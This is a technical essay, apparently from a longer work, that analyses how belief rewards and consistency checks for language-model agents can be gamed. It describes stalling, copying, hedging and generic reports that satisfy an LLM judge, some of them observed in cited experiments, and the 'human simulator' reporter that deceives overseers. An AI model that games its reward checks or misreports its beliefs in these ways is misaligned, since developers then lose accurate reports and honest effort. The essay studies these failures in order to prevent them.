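Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the gap is much wider. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. It could depend on whether the question has an even number of letters. Now take a probe with p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h:

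loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0 + 0

The first term cancels, and the second is zero because one of h and 1 − h is always zero. No probe can have a lower loss, so a probe that counts letters scores as well as a perfect probe for truth.

A second theorem covers real probes, which never output exactly 0 or 1. Given any probe and any rule for answering the questions, we can construct a new probe that gives the rule's answer to every question. On each question where the original probe and the rule disagree, we replace both of the probe's probabilities with 1 minus their value. The new probe has the same loss as the original, under a corrected version of the loss that treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike.

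As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, the theorems show only that such probes exist. The fitting procedure might never find them, and a simple probe might not be able to represent them. They therefore ran experiments to see what CCS does find. In one, they took a set of prompts about film reviews and added "Banana" to the end of a random half and "Shed" to the end of the rest. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative fell to 50%, which is chance. In many of the 50 runs, which differed only in the probe's starting values, the CCS probe instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

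In a more realistic version, the prompt included a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one in the answer, rather than representing the opinion itself.

The researchers planted the distraction in both experiments, and the same methods classified the reviews well with ordinary prompts. The CCS loss seems to have had little to do with either result, because principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that ignores consistency, made similar predictions. Both methods apparently found whatever was most prominent in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) starts from the same difficulty, that the most prominent feature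 left after CCS removes the difference between the "Yes" and "No" texts may not be knowledge. When two candidates pass a check equally well, something other than the check determines which one the method finds, and it may or may not favour the truth.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that only a few features resemble truth. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and any of these sets of beliefs could be as consistent under negation as the truth is. A defender of CCS could reply that researchers can list the features that resemble truth and pick out the right one, but this reply assumes there are only a few.

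Belief rewards train the whole model, whereas CCS trains only a small probe. The whole model can represent far more rules than a probe can, so it is more likely to be able to learn an arbitrary solution. But most belief rewards, unlike CCS, also compare the report with something outside it, such as an observation or a simulator's record, which makes arbitrary solutions less likely to pass. The theorem applies directly only when a check compares a model's statements with one another.

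### A reporter that predicts what people would believe

Adding human judgment brings in outside information, but it also introduces an alternative to the honest reporter that is harder to detect than a letter-counting probe. In the thought experiment from Christiano, Cotra and Xu's report for the Alignment Research Center, a model called the predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a sequence of actions. A second component, the reporter, has access to the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" The developers train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

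Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that training could produce. The direct translator puts the predictor's information about the diamond into words. The human simulator reports what a person who saw the video and the actions would believe. When people label the training cases correctly, the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. If people sometimes mislabel cases, the human simulator has a lower loss because it copies their mistakes. Outside training, a thief might tamper with the camera so skilfully that nobody could tell from the video. The direct translator would then report the theft, while the human simulator would report that the diamond was safe.

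The human simulator responds to evidence, and its answers change in the right direction whenever a person watching would notice the change. It tracks the world in easy cases but not in hard ones, so tests on easy cases would not expose it.

Christiano and colleagues consider whether consistency checks across many cases would expose it. Suppose an innocent-looking action, X, is actually a first step in corrupting the camera. After X there is a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the vault really stops the thief, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. A person who doesn't understand X would consider tampering and real safety equally likely explanations for a diamond that looks safe. The reporters' answers, averaged over many such cases, would be:

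| Reporter | Camera tampered with | Diamond safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.5% |

The direct translator's last figure is what two unrelated events would give, since 1% of 49% is about 0.5%. If the events were unrelated in the human simulator's answers, they would occur together about 6% of the time. Instead, its answers imply that a safe diamond and a tampered camera almost never occur together, and training could penalise this suspicious pattern.

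A reporter could learn which patterns a consistency check penalises and adjust its answers to avoid them. Christiano and colleagues call this playing the "look consistent game". They suspect that a winning strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency checks would be enough to determine the truth, whereas people usually need other grounds, such as simplicity, to choose between consistent stories. They call this argument "very far from watertight".

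Christiano and colleagues' main doubt is about how much computation the reporter would need to hide the pattern. It has to know in which direction people's expectations are wrong, and finding out could mean running the predictor on many other cases. Honest answers might then be the easiest way to pass. They also describe how the reporter could avoid those extra runs, by using a model of the world that is better than a person's but much smaller than the predictor. They trained no model to test any of this, so it remains open whether honesty or pretence takes more computation. Still, their argument suggests that a check could be useful even if tracking the world isn't the only way to pass, as long as every other way takes more computation.

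### Scoring rules that reward honest probabilities

The best reply to the underdetermination argument comes from the theory of forecasting, which shows that for some checks, only an honest report of the evidence earns the highest average score.

A scoring rule takes a stated probability and what actually happened, and returns a number. Let S(P, Q) be the average score of a forecaster who states the probabilities P when the forecaster's real probabilities are Q. The rule is proper if

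S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P

A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters maximise their expected score only by reporting what they believe. Here a higher score is better, as it is for Gneiting and Raftery. Most recent work reverses the sign and minimises the score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

Not every reasonable-looking rule is proper. Suppose a claim has a true probability of 0.6 and the agent states r. A linear score pays the probability that the report gave to what actually happened, which is r if the claim turns out to be true and 1 − r if it doesn't:

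average linear score = 0.6r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.4 + 0.2r

This increases all the way to r = 1, so the agent does best by claiming certainty. The Brier score instead takes each possible outcome, squares the difference between its stated probability and what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if it didn't), adds up the squares and makes the total negative:

average Brier score = −2[0.6(1 − r)² + 0.4r²] = −2(r − 0.6)² − 0.48

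This is highest when r is exactly 0.6.

| Stated probability | Average linear score | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | −0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | −0.56 |
| 1 | 0.60 | −0.80 |

The logarithmic score in RLVB's belief term is also strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery also discuss a rule that is proper but not strictly proper, which gives a score of 1 if the outcome with the highest forecast probability occurs and 0 otherwise. With a true probability of 0.6, every report above 0.5 scores 0.6 on average, so the score doesn't distinguish mild confidence from certainty. ReBel's true-or-false claims have a similar limitation, because an agent does best to mark a claim true whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.99.

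A strictly proper rule rewards tracking as well as honesty. In the cup task, giving each cup a probability of ¼ earns a Brier score of −0.75 wherever the cylinder is. After cups 1 and 3 are lifted, giving ½ each to cups 2 and 4 earns −0.5, while certainty about cup 4 averages −1. The constant report is calibrated in the forecaster's sense, but it scores lower than the report that uses the lifts. Gneiting and Raftery show that every strictly proper rule (apart from some irregular ones) corresponds to a strictly convex function that gives the average score of an honest report, so evidence that changes the posterior raises an honest agent's score on average.

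So for claims that a strictly proper rule scores, a report that tracks the world and one that ignores the evidence can't tie for the highest average score, but the difference may be small. In the example above, stating 0.5 instead of 0.6 lowers the average score by only 0.02, because the loss grows with the square of the error. A limited number of noisy training episodes may therefore not reveal which report scores higher on average.

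Properness also assumes that the reporter can't influence the outcome. McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). When it fails, strictly proper rules can reward forecasters for manipulating the world through their forecasts, as Chan shows in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022).

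Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability r that a share price will rise, and the forecast encourages buyers, so that the price rises with probability 0.2 + 0.7r. A forecast of ⅔ would be accurate, because it would make the probability ⅔, and its average Brier score is −0.44. A forecast of 1 makes the probability 0.9, so it is wrong by 0.1, but it scores higher, at −0.20, because it makes the outcome more predictable.

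Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, simulated forecasts that influence their own outcomes and found errors above 5 to 10% in many of the simulations. They also proved that, when there are two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, certain scoring rules can bring the best-scoring report as close to accurate as desired. No rule can do this with more than two outcomes. Chan's solution adds audits to the scoring. A language-model agent can influence outcomes even if nobody reads its report, because it also chooses the next action.

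The other assumption is that someone eventually sees the outcome, because otherwise there is nothing to score a claim against. If the developer scores the claim against a substitute, a strictly proper rule rewards the correct probability of the substitute. After action X, the diamond in the vault has a 1% chance of being safe and about a 50% chance of looking safe on camera. A reporter asked whether the diamond is safe, but scored on what the camera shows, would score best on average by answering about 50%.

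## Cheap ways to pass

To report what the evidence supports, an agent has to combine everything it has seen so far. Some reports skip most of this work and still score well. Researchers have seen a few of these in training, while others follow from a check's formula but have not been observed.

### Restating the last observation

An agent can get full marks on Agent-BRACE's state-tracking term by copying what it has just seen into its report and forgetting the rest. Singh and colleagues use this term to measure whether a belief incorporates the latest observation. Suppose the previous belief has ten claims, and a new observation reveals two facts and contradicts one of the ten. An agent that reports only what it just saw gets full marks, even though it has dropped nine claims that the observation didn't contradict.

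| New belief | New facts captured | Stale claims | State tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds both facts and keeps all ten old claims | 2 of 2 | 1 of 12 | 0.92 |
| Copies the observation and drops the old claims | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 |

The copy scores higher, although it drops nine claims that may still be true. It is also useless to the policy model, which already receives the current observation.

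Other parts of Agent-BRACE discourage copying. The prompt requires the belief model to cover the agent's location, the exits, the objects that matter for the goal, the inventory and the progress made. A policy model that gets no record of the past will also fail more often, which lowers the success term. The beliefs that Singh and colleagues print do keep older facts. In one example, the agent opens a door in a pantry, and the game's reply mentions only the room, the door and the agent's empty hands, but the new belief still records the empty shelf from the step before. A few chosen examples can't rule out copying, but so far the argument for it is based on the formula.

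A similar shortcut for predictions is to predict that nothing will change, which weather forecasters call a persistence forecast. VAGEN's Sokoban puzzles have one box, so a program that checks a prediction has three positions to compare: the player, the box and the target. If the next move shifts only the player, repeating the current positions gets two of the three right, even if the agent doesn't understand what its move will do.

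### Choosing actions that reveal nothing

An agent can also make its predictions come true by choosing actions with predictable results. In many text games, the command "look" repeats the description of the room. Suppose the check tests three claims at each step, and an agent that explores passes two of them because new places contain surprises. An agent that repeats "look" passes all three, because its claims are about things already in view. ReBel's consistency reward is then ⅔ per step for the explorer and 1 per step for the other agent.

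The difference builds up over a long episode. In their ALFWorld experiments, Tang and colleagues allow 30 steps and multiply rewards by 0.95 for each step of delay. Suppose that success pays 1, that the explorer succeeds at its ninth step, and that w is the weight of the belief reward. The discounted totals are:

explorer = 0.66 + 4.9w

agent that only looks = 15.7w

Looking earns more reward once w exceeds about 0.06. If the reward for success were 10, w would have to exceed about 0.6. A developer can therefore remove the incentive by giving the belief reward a small enough weight, but longer tasks need smaller weights.

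None of the three systems that score written beliefs in their main version seems to have this problem in practice. ReBel's update doesn't simply maximise the totals above, because part of each advantage depends only on success at the task. The average length of an ALFWorld episode also fell from about 29.9 steps to 9.2 as Tang and colleagues trained their agent, whereas stalling would have made episodes longer. In VAGEN, the tasks with a belief reward last at most three or four turns. An agent earns 6 for four turns of perfect statements and correct formatting, and 10 for success. In Agent-BRACE, the belief model doesn't choose actions and the policy model gets no reward for beliefs.

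Philosophers and neuroscientists discuss a version of this problem as the dark-room objection. It challenges the theory, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, that brains work by minimising prediction error, the difference between what they expect to sense and what they do sense. The objection is that an animal built this way should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing there would surprise it, but real animals don't do this.

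Friston and other defenders of the theory reply that prediction error depends on what the animal expects. An animal that expects to eat and move about would soon find the dark room surprising, because it would get hungry. Critics answer that this relabels the animal's needs as predictions. Even if the defenders are right about brains, their reply doesn't help much with an agent in a text game. An agent that keeps repeating "look" never gets hungry, and it correctly predicts the same room every time. The developer has to give it some other reason to stop. This could be a task reward that outweighs the belief reward, or a penalty for delay, such as the 0.1 that VAGEN deducts for each step the task remains unfinished.

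Another reply is that an animal minimising its error over a lifetime ought to explore, because what it learns now will improve its later predictions. For a trained agent, this holds only if the check will eventually test its predictions about places it hasn't seen. Under a next-observation check, the agent can avoid those tests by staying in familiar places for the whole episode.

Some reinforcement-learning methods use the opposite incentive, a curiosity reward that the agent gets when its predictions fail. This reward sends the agent towards unfamiliar places, but the agent may also collect it indefinitely by watching the static on an untuned television, which it can never learn to predict. Rewarding the agent for what it learns is more promising, since it learns nothing from either a dark room or random static.

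### Starting low

One way to pay for learning is to reward each increase in the agent's belief in the true answer. Let bₜ be the probability that the report at step t gives to the true answer:

reward at step t = bₜ − bₜ₋₁

When we add these payments up, every probability between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel:

(b₁ − b₀) + (b₂ − b₁) + … + (b_T − b_T₋₁) = b_T − b₀

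The total is the final belief minus the initial belief, so an agent that stalls, learning nothing and keeping its report the same, earns nothing. But an agent can earn more by understating its initial belief. In the cup task, suppose the cylinder is under cup 4 and each agent lifts cups 1, 3 and 2 in turn. The table shows the probability each agent reports for cup 4.

| | Before any lift | After cup 1 | After cups 1 and 3 | After cups 1, 3 and 2 | Total reward |
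|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest agent | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Agent that starts low | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.95 |

The extra 0.2 comes entirely from the first payment, so discounting later rewards does little to remove it.

At the start, the agent doesn't know which cup is the right one, so it has to report a low probability for all four to be sure of gaining. A check can prevent this by requiring the probabilities to add up to 1. Then, if the cylinder is equally likely to be under any cup, the starting probability the agent gives to the true cup will average ¼ over many episodes whatever it reports, so it gains nothing on average by starting low on some cups. But if the agent attaches a separate level of certainty to each claim, as in Agent-BRACE, it can call all four cups "unlikely".

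A developer might use logarithms instead, giving a reward of log bₜ − log bₜ₋₁ at each step. The intermediate terms still cancel, leaving a total of log b_T − log b₀, but the agent can now gain by starting with unfounded confidence, even when its probabilities have to add up to 1. If an agent honestly starts with ¼ on each cup, log b₀ is log ¼, or −1.39. If it starts with 0.97 on one cup and 0.01 on each of the others, log b₀ averages −3.46. When both agents end up certain of the right cup, the honest one gets a total reward of 1.39 and the other gets 3.46 on average.

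The developer can close this loophole by measuring the first increase from a fixed value, such as the known starting probability of 0.25. The total reward then depends only on the final report. Rewarding increases without penalizing decreases would be much worse, because the agent could alternate between reporting 0.25 and 0.75 and earn 0.5 on every second step.

None of ReBel, VAGEN, Agent-BRACE and RLVB rewards increases in belief, so their results give no evidence about whether agents learn to start with a low belief.

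### Saying little

Agent-BRACE's state-correctness term is the share of checkable claims that are correct, with half credit for true claims that carry a badly wrong label. A belief with two claims, both correct, scores 1, while a belief with nine correct claims out of twelve scores 0.75, even though it contains more than four times as many true claims.

The other terms partly offset this. Suppose again that the observation reveals two new facts. A short belief restates them and labels one "confirmed" and the other "almost certain". A long belief makes twelve claims, including both facts. Nine are true and three are false, and one of the false claims is stale. Half of its labels are "confirmed", and the rest are spread evenly over three other labels.

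| Term | Short belief | Long belief |
|---|---|---|
| State correctness | 1 | 0.75 |
| State tracking | 1 | 0.92 |
| Label diversity | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Sum of the three | 2.36 | 2.31 |

The short belief is slightly ahead, but the long belief earns more overall if its extra information raises the average discounted success by more than about 0.05. That seems likely in a task that needs memory, though the agent benefits from it only over many episodes, whereas the short belief gains its advantage at every step.

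A check can also penalise a report for what it leaves out. Suppose there are twelve facts to report. Under the F1 measure that VAGEN uses for some comparisons, the short belief has perfect precision but covers only a sixth of the facts, so it scores 0.29. The long belief scores 0.75. But someone has to decide which facts belong in a complete report. If the list includes things the agent has had no chance to find out, the agent is penalised for admitting that it doesn't know them.

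During Agent-BRACE's training, state correctness rose from about 0.2 to 0.65. This could be because the agent's claims became more accurate or because it made fewer, safer ones, and a count of claims per belief would help show which. The beliefs that Singh and colleagues print contain five to nine claims each, so at least these have not shrunk to a line or two.

In ReBel's formula, a belief is a set of claims from a fixed list, and any claim left out of the set counts as false. The agent is therefore penalized for omitting a claim that turns out to be true. It can still leave claims untested if the observability mask never selects them.

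### Hedging, guessing and false doubt

The scoring formula determines whether an agent benefits from being vague or overconfident. RLVB's log score on its own would make naming all four cups safer than guessing, while a linear score rewards claims of certainty most. When every claim is either true or false, as in ReBel, another option is to deny nearly everything.

In the ALFWorld episode that Tang and colleagues print, the opening description lists 25 places, including cabinets, drawers and countertops. Suppose an agent has to judge the claim "the mug is here" for each place. If it marks all 25 claims false, it will be right about every place it visits until it finds the mug. In the cup task, the report "under none of the cups" also marks every claim false, and it gets three of the four right once every claim is settled. It scores ¾, the same as the justified "2 or 4", although the agent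 knows that the cylinder is under one of the cups.

An honest agent would also write such a report if it had to call each claim "true" or "false". Before the search begins, each of the 25 claims is probably false, so the agent would deny them all, and its report would omit that the mug must be somewhere.

Agent-BRACE lets the belief model express degrees of certainty, but it can reward doubt that the evidence doesn't justify. Suppose a belief contains two facts that the agent has just observed, so both deserve the label "confirmed". The table shows how two of the reward terms change if the belief model labels one of these facts "possible" instead.

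| Labels | State correctness | Label diversity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "confirmed" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One "possible", and the judge calls the label badly wrong | 0.75 | 0.36 | 1.11 |
| One "possible", and the judge accepts the label | 1 | 0.36 | 1.36 |

The wrong label raises the sum even when the judge catches it.

The prompt requires the label "confirmed" for anything the agent has directly observed, but the trained belief model shows signs of unjustified doubt. In the pantry example, it labels the shelf's location in the pantry "probable" while describing the shelf as "currently empty as observed". In another example, it labels an exit "possible" through a door that it describes as explicitly open. Singh and colleagues present both examples as good uses of the labels. In other lines of these examples, the model does use the labels well, marking the contents of unvisited places as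 possible or unknown.

In the first few steps of an episode, 68% of the claims labelled "unknown" were true according to the judge, as were 54% in steps 10 to 15. Singh and colleagues call the model underconfident and consider this safer than overconfidence, because an agent that doubts its beliefs will keep gathering evidence. They may be right, but a reward for spreading labels would probably also lead the model to label true claims "unknown". The diversity score rose from 0.3 to 0.65 during reinforcement learning, so much of the spread appeared after the belief model had finished learning from another model's examples. Some of the spread may reflect real uncertainty, and repeating the training with only the diversity term removed could show how much.

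Labelling every claim "possible" would even have beaten the trained model on one measure of calibration. Singh and colleagues convert each label to a probability and take the average squared difference from the truth, so lower is better. Their model's error falls from 0.40 at the start of an episode to 0.28 by step 14. "Possible" counts as 0.5, so using it for every claim gives an error of 0.25 whatever the evidence is. Singh and colleagues give 0.25 as the score expected by chance and say the model stays below it, but 0.40 and 0.28 are both above it.

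The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because the conversion treats "unknown" as a probability of zero. If the model outputs "unknown" for whether a door is locked, and the door is locked, it gets the largest possible error. The improvement over the episode is still evidence that the labels respond to what the agent sees.

### Writing what a judge accepts

When a language model scores the report, an agent can learn which statements the judge tends to accept. This is the best documented of the easy ways to pass. In the VAGEN experiments, Wang and colleagues found that some agents had learned generic statements that fit many situations and satisfied the judge without necessarily reflecting the current state in any detail. They saw this most clearly in agents trained with their method for assigning credit to individual turns, which makes training more effective at increasing whatever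 reward is used.

The navigation task's training prompt includes a worked example in which the agent predicts "I will be closer to the garbage" before walking towards a garbage can. This prediction doesn't mention distance, direction or anything else in the room, and almost any sensible move would make a prediction of this kind true. The agent could start making such predictions by copying the example, although Wang and colleagues don't identify this phrase as one that the trained agents overused.

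If a detailed prediction satisfies the judge 60% of the time and a generic one 95% of the time, the generic prediction earns an average of 0.175 more per turn at VAGEN's weight of 0.5. That is small compared with the 10 points for completing the task. But once most attempts succeed, most earn the same task reward, so small differences in the belief reward have more influence on what the agent learns to write.

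Shorter and more uniform reports alone don't prove that an agent is gaming the judge. Wang and colleagues saw varied descriptions turn into concise templates both with and without the belief reward, and they consider this a common effect of reinforcement learning. A template can also be informative if the agent fills it with the right positions. The generic statements are a problem because the same words fit many different states.

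VAGEN's full method, which combines the belief reward with the turn-level credit method, scored an average of 0.82 across the tasks, compared with 0.76 without either. An agent can evidently get better at a task while part of its written belief becomes less informative, so anyone who judged the written beliefs by task success could miss the change.

Wang and colleagues' remedies are structured evaluation and a penalty for repetition. Structure helps because a program can compare positions only if the agent's report states them, and "closer to the garbage" doesn't state one. The penalty discourages repetition more directly, but it could also discourage an agent from repeating a claim that is still true.

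Gaming can be much more extreme when a judge's verdict is the only reward. In a 2025 experiment, a model trained against a language-model judge ended up writing only short openings with no content, which the judge marked as correct.

Robots can exploit a judge without writing anything. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot on a nut-assembly task, using only a vision-language model's verdicts on whether video showed the robot succeeding. The judged reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task in five runs. Judges of this kind often reported success too early, for instance when the robot had only picked up the object. The experiment shows that training can keep increasing a judge's score without improving what the judge is supposed to measure. It doesn't show how often a judge of stated beliefs would fail,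 because it only tested judgments of task success.

Gumbsch and colleagues reduce such errors by improving the judge's instructions before training begins. A second model proposes new wording, and they test the wording on a few demonstrations for which a person has marked when the task is complete. The score for each version is:

score = share of unfinished attempts correctly rejected + 0.01 × share of finished attempts correctly accepted

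Gumbsch and colleagues give so little weight to the second part because false acceptances do the most damage in training. But this score can be gamed too, because instructions that lead the judge to reject everything score 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. Once the search finds such instructions, it rarely recovers, so they run it several times from different starting points and keep the best result. With the improved instructions, their robots learned better across a range of simulated tasks. A similar procedure could improve a judge of stated beliefs, provided the developer had examples of uninformative reports for it to reject.

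### Wrong predictions in a successful episode

ReBel's kitchen agent tracked the mug but kept predicting objects that weren't there. Its predictions are a closer example of what a low-effort report might look like. In the table, a predicted object counts as present only if its number also matches, as in "apple 2".

| Step | Action | Prediction | What the agent then saw | Predicted objects present |
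|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go to countertop 1 | Nine objects | Six objects | 1 of 9 |
| 2 | Go to countertop 2 | Eight objects | Seven objects, including the mug | 1 of 8 |
| 3 | Take the mug | It will pick up the mug | It picked up the mug | Prediction correct |
| 4 | Go to the sink | Nine objects | A glass bottle and a spatula | 0 of 9 |
| 5 | Clean the mug | The same nine objects in the sink | A message that it had cleaned the mug | 0 of 9 |
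| 6 | Go to the coffee machine | A long list of food and utensils | Nothing on the machine | None |
| 7 | Put the mug in the machine, in wording the game didn't allow | The same list | Nothing on the machine | None |
| 8 | Move the mug to the machine | The same list | Not printed | Unknown |

The errors at steps 1, 2 and 4 are understandable because the agent had not yet visited those places. The errors at steps 5, 7 and 8 are harder to excuse. At step 5, the agent had just seen the glass bottle and the spatula in the sink, but it still predicted the same nine absent objects. At steps 7 and 8, it had already seen that the coffee machine was empty.

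Some scoring methods would reward such lists. For example, a check might score the agent on the share of the object kinds it saw that it had predicted, with no deduction for wrong guesses. The list for countertop 1 includes two of the five kinds that were there, and the list for countertop 2 includes three of seven. An agent that admitted it didn't know what was on the countertops would score zero, so it would do better to list many common kitchen objects for any place it hadn't seen. Tang and colleagues give no formula for ReBel's score for keywords in the expected observation, so it may or may not work this way.

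One episode shows that an agent trained with ReBel's full method can complete a task while writing predictions that ignore what it has seen. The agent correctly reported where the mug was, but its predictions would mislead a reader about nearly everything else in the kitchen.

Tang and colleagues chose this episode as an illustration, so it can't show how common these predictions are. The model may also have picked up the habit of listing objects from the 390 expert episodes that taught it the report format, before reinforcement learning and the belief reward began. To find out whether the belief reward played a part, one could compare the predictions of three versions of the model: one trained only on the expert episodes, one trained with every part of ReBel except the belief reward, and the full system. If the lists became longer or less responsive to evidence only in the full system, that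 would strongly suggest that the belief reward had encouraged the change.

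## When training finds the shortcut

A shortcut for passing a check does harm only if training makes it more common. Training moves a model towards whatever earns more reward than the alternatives it tries, so it matters whether the shortcut earns more in total than an honest report, and whether the update ever compares the two. Most of the evidence on both points for belief rewards comes from formulas, but researchers have seen models go wrong when trained on consensus rewards, which a model earns by agreeing with itself.

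### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

An extra reward can easily change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. Its designers rewarded it for getting closer but didn't penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in small circles.

Ng and colleagues proved that one form of extra reward never causes this problem. The developer gives every state a number, its potential Φ, and pays the agent for the change in potential at each step:

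shaping reward = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the discount factor. Adding this reward never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that adding any extra reward without this form makes a worse policy optimal in some task.

The first result holds because, when the discounted potential-based rewards over an episode are added up, the potentials between the start and the end cancel. The intermediate beliefs cancel in the same way when a developer rewards each increase in belief. If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(starting state), whatever the agent does.

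Suppose the potential is 1 while an agent knows where a mug is, and 0 before it finds out and after the episode ends. With a discount of 0.95, an agent that finds the mug at its third step and finishes at its ninth gets 0.857 for the discovery. It then loses 0.194 over the next five steps and 0.663 at the end, which brings the total to zero. The early reward can still speed up learning because it comes right after the discovery.

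ReBel and VAGEN reward the accuracy of each belief report rather than a change in potential, and they never subtract that reward later. An agent therefore gets more reward the longer it keeps writing reports that pass the check.

A developer could turn a belief reward into a shaping reward by treating the agent's latest report as part of the state and using its accuracy as the potential. That would remove the risk but defeat most of the reward's purpose. If an agent can do its task perfectly from the history alone while writing empty reports, that policy is optimal for the task reward, so by the theorem it stays optimal after shaping. Shaping might still help the agent learn the task faster. But a developer who wants accurate reports for their own sake needs a reward that changes which policies are optimal, and the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover such a reward.

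### When finishing costs reward

An agent can gain by stalling when exploration would make its predictions fail. But finishing a task can cost reward even when every report passes. Take ReBel's ALFWorld settings, with a limit of 30 steps and a discount of 0.95, and suppose that success pays 1 and a perfect report pays w at every step. One agent finishes at step 9, and another never finishes:

finishes at step 9 = 0.66 + 7.4w

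lingers for 30 steps = 15.7w

Lingering pays more once w exceeds about 0.08. In general, if the limit is T steps and the first agent finishes at step n, lingering pays more when

w > (1 − γ) ÷ (γ − γ^(T − n + 1))

With no discounting, this becomes 1 ÷ (T − n). The table gives the threshold for an agent that could finish at step 9.

| Discount factor | Limit of 30 steps | Limit of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
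| 0.95 | 0.080 | 0.053 |
| 0.99 | 0.053 | 0.017 |
| 1 (no discounting) | 0.048 | 0.011 |

A belief weight of 0.1 looks small next to a success reward of 1, but it exceeds every threshold in the table.

A more capable agent would earn even more by waiting until step 30 to finish. Its reward would be 15.7w + 0.23, which is more than it would get for finishing at step 9 once w exceeds about 0.053. It would succeed every time, so a developer who looked only at the success rate would miss the problem, but the length of its episodes would reveal it.

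One possible remedy is to subtract 1 from every score, so that a perfect report scores zero and a faulty one scores below zero. An agent that lingers with perfect reports then earns zero, so finishing is better at any weight. But an agent that explores still loses reward for its mistakes. If its reports pass two-thirds of their tests on the way to success at step 9, it earns 0.66 − 2.5w, and repeating "look" for 30 steps becomes the better choice once w exceeds about 0.27. If the environment lets the agent quit, the negative scores also give it a reason to quit early.

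ReBel's results show no sign of lingering. Its episodes fell to about a third of their original length during training, while episodes under GRPO, which had no belief reward, barely shortened. However, Tang and colleagues don't give the weight of the belief reward, so the weight may have been below the threshold. They also don't report episode lengths for the version of ReBel that lacks only the belief reward. ReBel's other parts could therefore have shortened the episodes, whether the belief reward helped or worked against them.

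### Comparing steps that share a belief

ReBel gives each step an advantage with two parts:

total advantage = episode advantage + 0.5 × step advantage

The episode advantage depends only on whether the task succeeded, compared with other attempts at the same task. The belief reward enters through the step advantage:

step advantage = (return from this step − mean return of its group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

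The group consists of the steps that state the same belief, so a report that always passes gains no direct advantage from passing. If no other step states that belief, the step advantage is zero.

Step advantages average zero in every group, and honest reports fall into different groups from an uninformative one. The update therefore never compares the two directly, and the step advantage gives the uninformative report no overall push in either direction. (Its advantage can still be positive early in an episode and negative late, because early steps have more payments ahead of them.)

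A report's score can still slightly affect what the agent learns to do at earlier steps. Suppose two attempts share a belief at step 4, but the agent writes the uninformative report at step 5 in only one of them. If that report scores better than the alternative, that attempt has a higher return from step 4, and the update reinforces what the agent did there. Training then favours actions that lead to situations where the agent tends to write reports that pass.

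Training is more likely to find the shortcut in the agent's actions than in its reports, because the update compares different actions taken under the same belief. Suppose that at 16 steps the agent has denied that the mug is in any of the cabinets. At eight of those steps it opens a cabinet, which sometimes proves it wrong, and it scores ⅔. At the other eight it repeats "look", which tests only what is already in view, and it scores 1. Suppose also that the attempts are otherwise equal and none of them succeeds.

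| Action | Belief reward | Step advantage | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a cabinet | ⅔w | −1 | −0.5 |
| Look again | w | +1 | +0.5 |

The weight w cancels out when the update divides by the standard deviation, so a weight of 0.01 discourages opening the cabinet as strongly as a weight of 1. (ReBel adds a small constant to the standard deviation, so the weight would matter again if it were tiny.) Lowering the weight is therefore a less reliable fix than the totals suggest.

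Tang and colleagues present the same property as a strength, because the agent still learns something about its beliefs from groups with no successful attempt. Such groups are common early in training. After learning the report format from expert episodes, their model solved 3.6% of ALFWorld tasks. If every attempt had that chance of success, about 56% of groups of 16 would contain no success. The true share was probably higher, since successes tend to cluster on the easier tasks.

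Once some attempts succeed, the episode advantage helps protect against the shortcut. If half the attempts succeed because the agent searched and half fail because it kept looking, the episode advantage favours searching by 2. If the group is split evenly between the two actions, the step advantage can favour looking by at most 2 on average, and ReBel halves this to 1, so searching still has the higher total advantage whatever the weight.

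The protection disappears again when every attempt succeeds, because the episode advantage is then zero for all of them. An agent that is one action away from finishing gains by waiting a step if w exceeds about 0.053. In an appendix, Tang and colleagues also define the return as a sum of only the belief scores over a short horizon. Under that version the weight wouldn't matter. If the horizon covered six steps, a step in the middle of an episode could have a discounted return of 5.3, while the step that finished the task would have a return of 1, so the update would discourage finishing. Since the trained agents finished quickly, this pressure was presumably weak or absent.

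All of this follows from ReBel's formulas, but Tang and colleagues did not test it experimentally. A simple test would count how often the agent repeats uninformative actions with and without the belief reward, in groups where every attempt fails.

### Why agreement often works

Consensus rewards make the effects of training easier to see, because researchers have mostly used them on questions with known answers. The model never sees those answers, but researchers can use them to track accuracy separately from the reward. The reward is working as intended if both rise, but the model has found a shortcut if the reward rises while accuracy falls.

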